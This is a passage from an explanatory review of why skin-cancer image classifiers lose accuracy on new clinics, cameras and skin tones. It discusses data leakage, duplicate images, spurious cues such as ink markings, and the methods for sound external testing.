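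The lesions were difficult, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The treating dermatologists' first-choice diagnoses had a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 80.0% for malignancy, a better combination than any of the four classifiers achieved, although the dermatologists could examine the patient. For 27 lesions, all four classifiers got every tested image wrong, while the dermatologists were right on 51.9% of those lesions.

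### Apps and health services

Newer networks also trail experienced doctors on everyday cases. In June 2026, Julien Anriot and colleagues published a comparison in *JAMA Dermatology* that used images of 1,117 cases. According to HealthDay's *Performance of AI human readers compared for skin lesion diagnosis* (2026), a modern foundation model did better than readers with less than three years of experience but worse than those with more than ten. The most experienced group was right 74.2% of the time (HCPLive, 2026). This gap doesn't show that the model lost accuracy on new data, because it may have trailed experts on familiar images too.

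The same caution applies to consumer apps. A Northwestern Medicine study, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026, tested ten skin cancer apps on photographs of lesions from nearly 200 patients. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports that no app met the accuracy benchmarks for both flagging suspicious lesions and ruling out benign ones. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who was not involved in the study, said that one app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because an app that caught a quarter of melanomas would miss 20 in a row only about three times in a thousand.

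An app's training data are usually unknown, so its failure can't be attributed to dataset shift alone. The classifier may have performed poorly even on its developer's own images, or the developer may have chosen a bad threshold. Blurred or badly framed photographs may also have caused errors.

The Basque health service chose Quantus Skin under a €1.6 million contract for medical imaging software. Civio's *Mole or cancer?* (2025) reports that the contract required a sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%. The company behind Quantus Skin, Transmural Biotech, trained it on just over 56,000 ISIC images and retrained it on images of 513 patients from the Ramón y Cajal Hospital in Madrid. Dermatologists at that hospital and researchers at a Madrid university then published an evaluation, with funding and technical help from the company, that found a melanoma sensitivity of 69.1% and a specificity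 of 80.2%.

Quantus Skin fell almost 16 points short of the sensitivity its contract required. Measuring a loss of accuracy would require a reliable earlier score, but the company's first study used online images and was never published in a journal. The Madrid evaluation was not external either, because the same hospital had supplied training images.

Transmural Biotech's chief executive told Civio that users had not followed the instructions for taking the pictures, and that results improved after the pictures were cropped properly. Civio points out that the Madrid doctors specialise in photographing suspicious lesions. Even if the chief executive is right, differences in cropping are a form of dataset shift, which a health service should expect when family doctors take the pictures. In July 2025 the Basque service said it was still testing the system.

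Some commercial systems reach high sensitivity in clinical use, according to their makers. Skin Analytics' company page *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives a sensitivity of 97% on 1,889 melanomas between December 2023 and November 2025. DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026) reports that MetaOptima's DermDx detected 296 of 298 skin cancers among 1,024 lesions in a British referral pathway.

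DermDx classified only about 273 of the lesions (26.7%) as low risk. Two of those were cancers, so it correctly classified about 271 of the 726 non-cancerous lesions, a specificity of about 37%. ADAE's specificity in New York was almost the same. A cautious threshold can therefore keep sensitivity high in a new clinic, if the clinic can handle the false alarms. Neither company's figures include a comparable score on familiar data, so they do not show how much accuracy the systems lost.

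### Why the losses cannot be averaged

In nearly every comparison with a known starting point, at least one important score fell, and the images, patients and diseases had all changed together. The kind of error differed between models. ADAE and the HCI model kept their sensitivity but raised more false alarms, while the network of Vaussenat and colleagues missed more melanomas. ModelDerm got worse in both respects. On MIDAS, ADAE's sensitivity rose by 0.1 points, its specificity fell by 24.3 points, and its AUC fell by about 0.04. An average of these three changes would not describe anything a patient or doctor could notice.

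Another problem with averaging across studies is that random guessing scores differently on each measure. It gives an AUC of 0.5, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.125 with eight classes. ModelDerm lost 18 points of AUC, which was half of its margin over random guessing. The best ISIC entry lost more points, 23 of balanced accuracy, but only about a third of its margin. Daneshjou and colleagues found that AUC fell from 0.92 to about 0.65 on DDI, a loss of nearly two thirds of the margin.

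A percentage drop in accuracy can mean either percentage points or a share of the original score. Combalia and colleagues describe the fall from 82.0% to 58.8% as 23.2%, meaning percentage points, but the fall is 28% of the original score. In the HAM10000-to-BCN20000 test, accuracy fell by 16.5 points, or a fifth of its original value, and the error rate nearly doubled, from 18.3% to 34.8%.

The studies also measure the loss from different starting points. The ISIC analysis compares two test sets whose sources both contributed training data, while Vaussenat and colleagues compare a new hospital with a held-out part of the training collection. For MIDAS, the earlier scores come from other teams' studies of other patients. ADAE's loss on MIDAS is about 0.04 when measured from its result in New York, and 0.13 when measured from its result in the 2020 challenge.

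## How far can the measured losses be trusted?

A measured loss is the difference between a network's score on held-out images from its training collection (the home score) and its score on an external dataset. A mistake in either score changes the loss. A common mistake is leakage, in which the network trains on the same lesions, or even the same photographs, that it is later tested on.

Test images of lesions from the training set raise a classifier's score, which exaggerates the measured loss if they are in the home test and reduces it if they are in the external test. Suppose a hypothetical classifier correctly diagnoses 80% of new lesions from its home clinic, 70% of new lesions from elsewhere, and 95% of lesions it has already trained on. Its true loss is 10 points. If 40% of the home test images show lesions from the training set, the home score rises to 86% and the loss appears to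 be 16 points. If the home test has no such overlap but 30% of the external images are copies of training images, the external score rises to 77.5% and the loss appears to be only 2.5 points.

Flaws in a classifier's original test don't change a low score on truly new images. Leakage in DeepDerm's original test, for example, could cast doubt on the size of its drop, but not on the 43.3% it scored on MIDAS.

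### Repeated lesions in HAM10000

HAM10000 contains 10,015 images of 7,470 lesions, and 1,956 of those lesions appear in two to six images each, taken from different angles or at different magnifications. These repeatedly photographed lesions account for 45% of the images, so splitting the images at random puts many of them in both the training and test sets.

This happened in DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000 shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels for quick experiments. For *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Kumar Abhishek, Aditi Jain and Ghassan Hamarneh got the original file lists from DermaMNIST's makers and compared them with HAM10000's lesion numbers. They found that 886 images, from 641 lesions, overlapped between the training and test sets. To fix this, they moved the affected images into the training set, which cut the test set from 2,005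 images to 1,227.

ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, scored higher after the leakage was removed, even though removing leakage should lower the score. Its accuracy was 0.754 on the original 224-pixel benchmark and 0.847 on the corrected split. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because the corrected version has more training images and a different test set. The original benchmark's 224-pixel images were also blurry, because they had been enlarged from 28-pixel ones. These scores therefore don't show how much the leakage raised accuracy. The 2.2 points that Vaussenat and colleagues lost on HAM10000 when they split the images by lesion are a more direct estimate, although a network that memorises more than theirs might gain more from leakage.

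Abhishek and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on all of HAM10000 and tested it on the official ISIC 2018 test set. Accuracy was 0.685, about 16 points lower than on the corrected split, and AUC was 0.896 instead of 0.953. The larger ResNet-50 scored about the same. So a large gap remains after correcting the split, even though the networks tested on the official set had more training images.

Accuracy must have fallen even on images from familiar sources, so this gap should not be read as the effect of moving to new hospitals. All but 316 of the test images come from the same sources as HAM10000. If ResNet-18 had kept its accuracy of 0.847 on those sources, it would have had to get 93% of the other 316 wrong to end up at 0.685, which is implausible. One possible reason for the drop on familiar sources is that the corrected test part is unusually easy. The repair removed most lesions with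 several pictures, and doctors may take more pictures of the lesions that worry them.

Splitting by lesion is also not quite enough. Abhishek and colleagues used software to find the most similar images in HAM10000 and found 18 pairs that show the same lesion under two lesion numbers. HAM10000's lack of patient numbers is a bigger problem. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, the PanDerm paper, uses a cleaned version of HAM10000 and describes it as keeping each patient's lesions together, but the public metadata only allow a split by lesion.

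### Duplicates in Fitzpatrick17k

Fitzpatrick17k has a different problem. The same photograph often appears more than once, in copies that differ in cropping, resolution or brightness, or are mirror images. Every file has a different checksum (a short code computed from its contents), so a search for identical files finds nothing. Abhishek and colleagues instead used a program that turns each image into a list of 960 numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 meaning identical.

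The program found 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95. A reviewer judged 1,402 of them (98.39%) to be true duplicates, 16 to be different images and 7 to be unclear. A second reviewer agreed on all but six pairs. In 93 pairs, the two images had different diagnoses, so a network could give the same answer for both copies and be marked wrong on one. In 803 pairs, the skin type labels differed. Some photographs appeared as many as ten times, and the collection also contained pictures of plants, animals and X-rays.

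Groh and colleagues had no separate test set either. They used the same images to choose the best stage of training and to report the final accuracy, which biases the reported accuracy upward even without duplicate images.

To clean the collection, Abhishek and colleagues kept one image from each group of duplicates, or none if the labels conflicted, and removed pictures that did not show skin. This left 11,394 of the 16,577 images. They may have removed too many. The reviewers checked pairs with similarity scores above 0.95, but the cleaning also appears to have used pairs between 0.90 and 0.95, and almost half of those had different diagnoses. Some of these pairs probably showed different diseases that look alike, which are the hardest cases to classify.

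The team then divided the cleaned images into training, validation and test parts and repeated Groh and colleagues' experiments, training each network three times:

| Test images | Training images after cleaning | Test images after cleaning | Accuracy after cleaning | Accuracy reported by Groh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 7,975 | 2,280 | 24.05% | 20.2% |
| All from Atlas Dermatologico | 6,129 | 2,395 | 16.62% | 27.4% |
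| All from DermaAmin | 2,175 | 6,832 | 5.16% | 11.4% |
| Verified by a dermatologist | 10,060 | 215 | 4.65% | 26.7% |

On the cleaned data, accuracy fell by 7.4 points when the network was trained on DermaAmin and tested on Atlas Dermatologico, and by 18.9 points in the opposite direction. But the training sets also shrank, from 7,975 images to 6,129 in the first case and 2,175 in the second. With 114 conditions, the average fell from 70 images per condition to 54 and 19. A network with 19 examples of each disease would do badly on any atlas, so the second loss in particular is weak evidence of dataset shift. A fair control would be a network trained on 2,175 images drawn at random from both atlases.

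On the original data, the network scored higher on the unfamiliar atlas than on a random sample (27.4% against 20.2%). Training size can't explain this, because the number of training images was almost the same (12,672 and 12,751). After cleaning, the network scored lower on the unfamiliar atlas. The most likely reason is that some photographs appear in both atlases, so before cleaning the network had already trained on some of the test images. This is the second kind of leakage, where copies in the external test hide a loss of accuracy.

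The result on verified images is harder to explain. Groh and colleagues reported a score of 26.7%, but the cleaning removed 133 of their 348 verified images. Abhishek and colleagues conclude that duplicates had inflated the original score. This is a reasonable alternative to the explanation that the verified images were easier because they were typical cases. But duplicates can't explain why the new score is only 4.65% (10 of 215 images). The verified images came from a random sample of the same collection, and this network had more training images than the one that scored 24.05% on the random split. The experiment may contain an error, and it would be unwise to rely on the 4.65% figure.

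### "External" tests that overlap with the training data

ISIC has released a new dataset for most of its challenges, and researchers sometimes treat one year's release as external to another's. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022), 1,940 images appear in at least two of the 2016, 2017 and 2018 datasets for outlining lesions, and 706 appear in all three. The 2016 training set has 900 images. In *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (2022), Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues also found overlap and duplicates among the diagnosis datasets from 2016 to 2020.

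*An Actinic Keratosis Auxiliary Diagnosis Method Based on an Enhanced MobileNet Model* used 327 images of actinic keratosis and 1,099 of benign keratosis from HAM10000, and the ISIC 2019 release for external validation. That release includes HAM10000, so unless the researchers removed the shared images, up to 327 of the 867 actinic keratoses and 1,099 of the 2,624 benign keratoses available for the external test were already in their own data.

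Datasets that volunteers repackage on the website Kaggle carry the same risk. In 2026, *Robustness of AI Models to Synthetic Data in Color Image Classification* screened one such skin collection for duplicates and related images, and kept only 6,786 of its 13,202 images and 8 of its 14 classes.

### Checking a claim of almost no loss

Srilakshmi Cherukuri and Srisailapu Vara Prasad report that *EnsembleSkinNet*, which combines four pretrained networks, reached an accuracy of 98.32% on HAM10000 and, without retraining, 96.84% on "ISIC 2020". If correct, these results would be strong evidence that a classifier trained on HAM10000 can work almost as well on other datasets.

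The *EnsembleSkinNet* paper reports 2,357 test images, which does not match the ISIC 2020 dataset. ISIC (2020) lists 33,126 training images and 10,982 test images, and has not published the labels for the test images. Cherukuri and Vara Prasad could have selected 2,357 of the training images, but they describe no such selection. Alfalahi, Karan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for privacy-preserving skin cancer classification using deep neural networks*, describe a Kaggle collection called "Skin Cancer ISIC" that has exactly 2,357 images in nine classes, and Poltekkes Semarang's *Skin Cancer ISIC.zip* (2024) gives the same count. The match suggests, but does not prove, that Cherukuri and Vara Prasad used the Kaggle collection and misnamed it.

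*EnsembleSkinNet*'s labels don't match those of either dataset. It chooses among HAM10000's seven classes, while the ISIC 2020 challenge was to distinguish melanoma from everything else. The Kaggle collection has a squamous cell carcinoma class, which HAM10000 lacks, and separates seborrheic keratosis from pigmented benign keratosis, which HAM10000 doesn't. To calculate accuracy on either dataset, the developers had to decide which answers counted as correct, but they don't report how they decided.

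Some of the test images could also come from HAM10000, because the Kaggle images come from ISIC, which hosts HAM10000 in its archive. Cherukuri and Vara Prasad describe a search for near-duplicates within HAM10000, but not between HAM10000 and the test images. Their data statement links only to HAM10000, so readers can't check for overlap. Even the real ISIC 2020 dataset would be only partly external, because Vienna and the University of Queensland contributed to it.

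The paper also gives two accuracies for DenseNet201, one of its comparison networks, on the same test, with 94.75% in a table and 95.42% in the text. Without knowing which images the developers used or how they matched the labels, readers can't treat the 1.5-point loss as evidence of good generalisation. None of this shows that 96.84% is wrong or that the test contained training images.

### How to run a sound external test

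Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, reviewed 125 studies and found that good scores usually came from curated datasets, internal validation or splits by image. They give more weight to studies that split by patient, use reliable labels, report complete results and test on independent data. In practice, a team could proceed as follows:

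1. Split the home collection by patient before training. The 33,126 training images in ISIC 2020 come from just over 2,000 patients, or about 16 images each, so a split by image would put most patients on both sides. If a collection has no patient numbers, split by lesion and say so.

2. Search for duplicates between the training and external collections as well as within each one, and include any pretraining images that are available. Compare what the images look like instead of relying on file names or checksums, and have a person check the matches.

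3. Publish the label mapping, with a list of the test images and the reason for each exclusion. Other researchers can then repeat the test, or see how the result changes if actinic keratosis counts as benign.

4. Fix the threshold beforehand, using only home validation images. A threshold chosen on the external images shows how the classifier would perform after someone had already tuned it for the new clinic.

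5. Report results for each class, with confidence intervals that reflect the number of patients. If a classifier finds 36 of the 52 melanomas in PAD-UFES-20, its sensitivity is 69%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 80% even if every image comes from a different patient. The "±" in many papers measures something else. Abhishek and colleagues give ±0.34 points for their random split of Fitzpatrick17k, which is the variation between three training runs. The uncertainty from having only 2,280 test images is about ±1.8 points.

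## What do the camera and the clinic contribute?

Even a sound external test cannot isolate how much of a loss in accuracy is due to the camera. To measure that, researchers have to change the picture while keeping the lesion the same. Several groups have done this and found that classifiers respond to parts of a picture unrelated to the disease.

### How a network picks up a false cue

A classifier is trained on images and their diagnoses, with no record of which pixels matter. If purple ink appears mostly in pictures of melanoma, linking the ink to melanoma reduces the loss, so training strengthens that link just as it would for a real sign of melanoma. Ink is probably also easier to learn than an irregular pigment pattern, because it has high contrast and looks much the same in every picture. Once the model can classify an image correctly from the ink, the loss on that image is small,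 so further training on it does little to teach the model about the lesion itself.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that clinics A and B each photograph 100 melanomas and 900 moles. Before taking the picture, the doctors at A draw around the lesions they intend to cut out. At B, a nurse marks every second lesion to keep the pictures in order.

| Clinic | Melanomas with ink | Moles with ink | Share of inked lesions that are melanoma |
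|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| B | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 10% |

At clinic A, ink is 16 times as common on melanomas as on moles. If the ink is otherwise unrelated to how a lesion looks, a network does best there by multiplying the odds of melanoma by 16 when ink is present and by about 0.2 when it is absent. At clinic B, ink is uninformative, but the network still adjusts the odds in the same way. A mole whose appearance alone suggests a 5% chance of melanoma scores 46% if it has ink, and a melanoma whose appearance suggests 50% scores 17% if it has none. With a threshold of 20%, the network wrongly flags the mole and misses the melanoma. Testing on held-out images from clinic A would not reveal the problem, because ink is just as useful in those images.

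Other cues work indirectly, by identifying the clinic. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) notes that dermatoscopes leave a dark ring around the edge of a picture, and that its shape differs between devices. In HAM10000, a ring typical of MoleMax images would point to a harmless lesion, since almost none of those images show melanoma.

These features are common. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, searched the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019 and counted three of them:

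| Feature | Origin | How it can become a false cue | Images in ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark border or corners | Lens and contact plate | Its shape identifies the device | 9,187 (36%) |
| Ruler | Doctors measuring the lesion | Doctors measure lesions that worry them | 3,445 (14%) |
| Ink | Doctors outlining the lesion | Doctors may mark lesions they plan to remove | 621 (2%) |
| Gel bubbles, reflections | Contact gel and lamp | Clinics differ in whether they use gel | Not counted |
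| Hair | Body site; shaving | It varies with site, age and sex | Not counted |
| Lighting, colour balance | Lamp, camera settings, later processing | Each clinic has its own typical colours | Not counted |
| Crop and zoom | Device and photographer | Some clinics take closer pictures | Not counted |

### Experiments that leave the lesion unchanged

In 2018, a research team photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas through a dermatoscope, drew on the skin with a violet surgical marker, and photographed the same lesions again. They ran both sets of images through a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports that specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8% on the marked images, as false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Sensitivity rose from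 95.7% to 100% because the classifier detected one more melanoma.

Differences in patients or diseases can't explain this change, because both sets showed the same lesions. But every lesion in the second set had ink, which is the worst case. If only 2% of a clinic's moles had ink, specificity would drop by less than one point.

The team also cropped the ink out of the marked pictures, and specificity rose to 97.2%, well above that for the unmarked pictures, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have cut away other misleading background, or made the lesion fill the frame as it did in the training images.

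Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, controlled the training data as well. They made versions of ISIC 2019 with an artificial lens border inserted into 10% to 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a network on each. They tested each network twice, once with the border in the same share of melanomas as in training and once with no inserted borders. Balanced accuracy with the border was 0.2 points higher for the 10% network and 7.0 points higher for the 90% network.

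Only the melanoma images differed between the two tests, and melanoma is one of eight classes. For the overall difference to be seven points, the 90% network's melanoma sensitivity must have been about 56 points lower without the border.

Rane and colleagues also examined the networks' layers. Early layers responded to the border even in a network that had never trained on it, but later layers filtered this response out. In a network trained with the border on 40% of melanomas, the response persisted up to the final scores. Finding traces of a ruler or a border inside a network therefore doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it.

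Real rulers are associated with melanoma too. Rane and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18. Because the labels they used mark only 260 images as containing a ruler, this correlation implies that about 85% of those images show melanoma, compared with 18% of the whole dataset. Wegley and colleagues found 13 times as many rulers in the same collection, so these 260 may not be typical of images with rulers.

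In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues looked for cues that nobody had thought to test. They trained image generators to alter a picture until a classifier changed its answer. This produced pairs of similar pictures, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Two dermatologists described the differences in thousands of pairs without knowing which picture was which. The team did this for five classifiers: DeepDerm, a 2018 version of ModelDerm, the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and an imitation of the 2020 ISIC winner.

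The most frequent difference was how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also consider. But the dermatologists also noted differences in hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture was. To test the effect of pinkness, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 ISIC images. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score, by up to 0.17, and raised Scanoma's. A new lamp could therefore cause one product to miss cancers and another to raise false alarms. The test measured changes in score, not accuracy, so it does not show how many diagnoses a clinic would get wrong.

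*Assessing Robustness of Deep learning Methods in Dermatological Workflow* (Mishra, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough estimate of how much poor image quality can reduce accuracy. The team trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of skin problem, mostly sent in by volunteers. Accuracy was 86.9% on clean images, 74.9% after the team added blur, and 68.3% after they turned up to 5% of the pixels black or white. On SD-198, a different collection of user photographs, it was only 32%. Accuracy therefore fell by 12 to 19 points with the simulated faults and by 55 on the new collection, but the larger drop reflects much more than the camera. The patients were also different, and a dermatologist had to fit SD-198's diagnoses into the ten classes, for example by putting green nails under "pigmented macule".

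If networks rely on the background, varying it during training should reduce that reliance. Attia and Mukherjee cut lesions out of HAM10000 images and placed them on synthetic skin of various tones. Their retrained network made just over a quarter as many errors caused by the background and was as accurate as before. The choice of skin tones mattered little, since the benefit came from making the background unrelated to the diagnosis. However, the main robustness test also used artificial background swaps, and the external test had only 100 images, so the benefit in a new clinic remains uncertain.

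### How much clinics' pictures differ

*Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets* (Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much different clinics' pictures differ overall, which experiments on one feature at a time don't show. It compared pictures of moles and melanomas from HAM10000, the Barcelona hospital and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The three collections differed clearly in brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and blur.

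The team then divided each collection by age and body site. Their reference group was HAM10000 patients over 30 with lesions on the torso, arms or legs. They compared every other group with it, using both pixel values and the outputs of a pretrained network. They analysed moles and melanomas separately so that they would not mistake a different share of melanomas for a difference between cameras. Images from the other two hospitals differed more from the reference group than HAM10000 images of younger patients or other body sites did, and the Barcelona images differed most.

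Fogelberg and colleagues call the differences between hospitals "technical", but their data do not establish this, because the metadata do not name the cameras and the hospitals' patients also differ in sun damage and in their reasons for visiting. The study does suggest that age and body site account for only a small part of the visible difference between these collections.

### From the dermatoscope to the phone

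Replacing a dermatoscope with a phone changes the picture far more than switching to another dermatoscope does. A phone photo lacks the magnification and the structures below the skin surface, and it may include shadows, clothing and neighbouring lesions.

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, measured the loss for four diagnoses. They developed a classifier on 11,259 images from HAM10000 and Derm7pt, a collection that pairs a dermoscopic image with a clinical photograph of each lesion. They then tested it, without any adjustment, on 1,376 phone photographs from PAD-UFES-20. The figures are averages over five training runs:

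| Measure | Held-out source images | Phone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 76.5% | 61.9% |
| AUC, averaged over diagnoses | 0.926 | 0.880 |
| Sensitivity: melanoma | 66.7% | 41.2% |
| Sensitivity: basal cell carcinoma | 78.9% | 64.7% |
| Sensitivity: moles | 86.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity: benign keratosis | 73.7% | 66.0% |

Performance dropped most on melanoma, and the classifier labelled 43% of the melanomas as moles. PAD-UFES-20 has only 52 melanoma images, so the 95% interval around the melanoma sensitivity of 41.2% is wide, from about 29% to 55%, but even its upper end is below the sensitivity on source images.

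Shakir and colleagues also measured how much of the loss came from the datasets' different mixes of diagnoses. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each class and averages the results over the classes. It fell by 19.4 points on the full datasets and by 14.8 points when they drew 52 images of each diagnosis from each dataset. The difference in mix therefore explains about a quarter of the loss on this measure. The team warns against attributing the rest to the phone, since the patients also differ and HAM10000's benign keratosis class is broader than PAD-UFES-20's.

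A purely dermoscopic classifier could lose more. This one also used each patient's age, sex and lesion site, and its development data appears to have included about 900 clinical photographs, judging by the number of Derm7pt images.

Mota, Cunha and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Meta-Domain Adaptation for Robust Skin Lesion Classification*, report far lower accuracy for a network without adaptation, at 0.35 on PAD-UFES-20 and 0.12 on DDI. Ordinary fine-tuning on images from those collections raised it to 0.71 and 0.50. The paper does not make clear how the team trained the unadapted network. If they trained it only on HAM10000, most of its errors on PAD-UFES-20 can't be due to hard pictures, because the same kind of network could classify many of them after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would also have taught the network the new collections' mix of diseases.

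Classifiers trained on clinical photographs may transfer better than those trained on dermoscopic images. *Clinical and dermoscopy image-based deep learning models for skin lesion diagnosis* (Oyedeji, 2024) compared networks trained on dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019 with networks trained on clinical photographs from PAD-UFES-20. The networks trained on photographs did better on unfamiliar images of both types. This is surprising because PAD-UFES-20 has less than a tenth as many images as ISIC 2019.

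DeGrave and colleagues found an exception. Their imitation of the ISIC winner was not trained on clinical photographs, yet it had the highest AUC of the five classifiers on photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. ModelDerm, which was trained only on photographs, did worst on dermoscopic images, though some of the others may have been trained on the test images, which would have given them an unfair advantage. The classifiers also differed in design and in the amount of training data, so the type of image probably isn't the only thing that affected their performance.

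Accuracy can also drop when the training and test images are all clinical photographs. *DermAI* (2025) trained networks on either PAD-UFES-20 or a new set of phone photographs, then tested them on images from both sources and from DDI. It concludes that clinics can't fully trust such models because their performance depends too much on where the images come from.

### Why varied photographs can help

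A change of photographer need not reduce accuracy. Rikhye and colleagues found that a large model built to diagnose skin conditions remotely did about equally well on photographs taken by patients and by clinicians. This doesn't contradict the losses on phone images, because both groups took ordinary photographs, so switching between them didn't remove a dermatoscope's magnification. Varied training data could also explain the result.

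If a developer pools the images from clinics A and B in the invented example, 130 of 200 melanomas and 495 of 1,800 moles have ink, and the ratio falls from 16 to 2.4. A network that still multiplied the odds of melanoma by 16 when it detected ink would make many errors on B's images, and training would adjust its weights to reduce them. With hundreds of phones, rooms and photographers, most cues tied to one source should become weaker still, while the lesion's own features remain useful everywhere. A patient's photograph would then differ from the training images in the same kinds of ways that those images differ from each other.

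The training data need to include clean images as well as flawed ones. When Mishra and colleagues trained their network on images with faulty pixels, its accuracy on such images rose from 68.3% to 80.9%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 86.9% to 75.6%.

Images of each diagnosis also have to come from many sources. If clinic B had supplied pictures of 900 moles and no melanomas, the classifier would have learned to treat everything typical of that clinic's pictures, including the lighting and the crop, as evidence that a lesion is harmless.

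## How much do skin tone, sex and age contribute?

A new clinic's patients may differ from those in HAM10000 as much as its cameras do. Attia and Mukherjee describe HAM10000 as strongly skewed toward light skin, so a network trained on it learns from few images of dark skin. Some tests have found a clear accuracy gap between light and dark skin, but even in the best-known of them, most of the accuracy loss also occurs on light skin.

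### Light and dark skin in DDI

Daneshjou and colleagues used DDI to test ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a third network they trained on HAM10000 alone. DDI contains matched lesions on light skin (types I–II) and dark skin (types V–VI). A group of dermatologists judged the same photographs.

The study has two versions. The HAM10000 network has an overall AUC of 0.65 on the 440 images in the 2021 preprint and 0.67 on the 656 images in the 2022 version. The 216 added images all show skin types III–IV, so the AUCs for light and dark skin are the same in both versions. The DDI results below come from the 2022 version, and the original scores come from the preprint.

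| AUC | Original test | DDI, all | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Common diseases, I–II | Common diseases, V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dermatologists' combined votes | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The HAM10000 network lost 25 points of AUC on DDI as a whole and 20 points on light skin (types I–II) alone. Four fifths of the loss would therefore have remained if it had done as well on every skin type as on light skin. Those 20 points include the effects of switching to clinical photographs and of testing only on biopsied lesions.

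All three networks did worse on dark skin than on light skin, by 9 to 15 points. The HAM10000 network had the largest gap, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 27 points. For the other two, the interval includes zero. The agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three were tested on the same lesions.

Photo quality probably doesn't explain the gap, since three dermatologists scored the images and found no significant difference between the groups. Rulers and ink markings don't explain it either, because although DeepDerm did worse on images with them, the dark-skin images had fewer of them.

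DDI's images of light and dark skin also show different mixes of diseases, which is a bigger problem. When Daneshjou and colleagues could not match a lesion on dark skin to one on light skin with the same diagnosis, they accepted one with a similar diagnosis, such as another non-melanoma cancer, to keep the ratio of malignant to benign lesions equal. As a result, common types make up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. DDI's uncommon cancers include mycosis fungoides (a skin lymphoma) and Kaposi sarcoma, neither of which is in HAM10000.

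Daneshjou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 564 images of common diseases. ModelDerm's gap disappeared, but the HAM10000 network still had a gap of 13 points and DeepDerm a gap of 9. These results are very uncertain because only 16 cancers on dark skin remained. The interval for the HAM10000 network runs from about −4 to 30 points, so the data are compatible with either no gap or a very large one.

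Even the common diseases may not be comparable across skin tones. The study counts acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on the palms and soles and under the nails, as ordinary melanoma. This subtype makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin, and it looks quite different from a melanoma on the back.

The dermatologists' AUC was 13 points lower on dark skin in the full set, but almost equal on common diseases (0.80 and 0.81). Their majority vote still caught a smaller share of the common cancers on dark skin. Unusual cancers seem to have reduced the dermatologists' ability to rank lesions by risk more than skin tone did.

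### Pooled results from other studies

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) reviews 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images. The pooled AUC was 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. By setting, the AUC was 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone use.

The skin tone comparison is based on only six studies, and Tjiu and Lu's method of assigning skin types is a weakness. Where a study didn't report Fitzpatrick types, they inferred them from descriptions such as "Asian" or "dark skin", or from the country where the study took place. For example, they treated Taiwan as types III–IV, but their comparison puts type III in the lighter group and type IV in the darker one, so a Taiwanese study belongs to neither group.

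Tjiu and Lu say they pooled only studies with a verifiable AUC for the skin tone groups, which should limit this problem. But if skin type was inferred from geography for any of those groups, the comparison is partly between countries, which have different hospitals and cameras.

The 7-point gap is smaller than the gaps in DDI. This may be because Tjiu and Lu's groups, unlike DDI's, share a boundary in the middle of the skin tone scale, where a small labelling error can put a patient in the wrong group.

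The 7-point gap for skin tone and the 9-point gap between specialist clinics and smartphones should not be added together. The studies in different settings also had different patients, so the two gaps may partly overlap.

### Why dark skin might be harder

There are at least three possible reasons for a gap between light and dark skin:

- **Too few examples.** The network has trained on few dark-skinned patients. It should then do badly on whichever skin types were missing from its training data, including light ones.
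- **Lower contrast.** A brown lesion stands out less against brown skin, so the photograph contains less information. A gap should then remain even if the network trains on equal numbers of light and dark images.
- **Different diseases.** The patients in the two groups have different conditions, some of them harder to recognise. The gap should then shrink when the comparison is limited to the same diseases.

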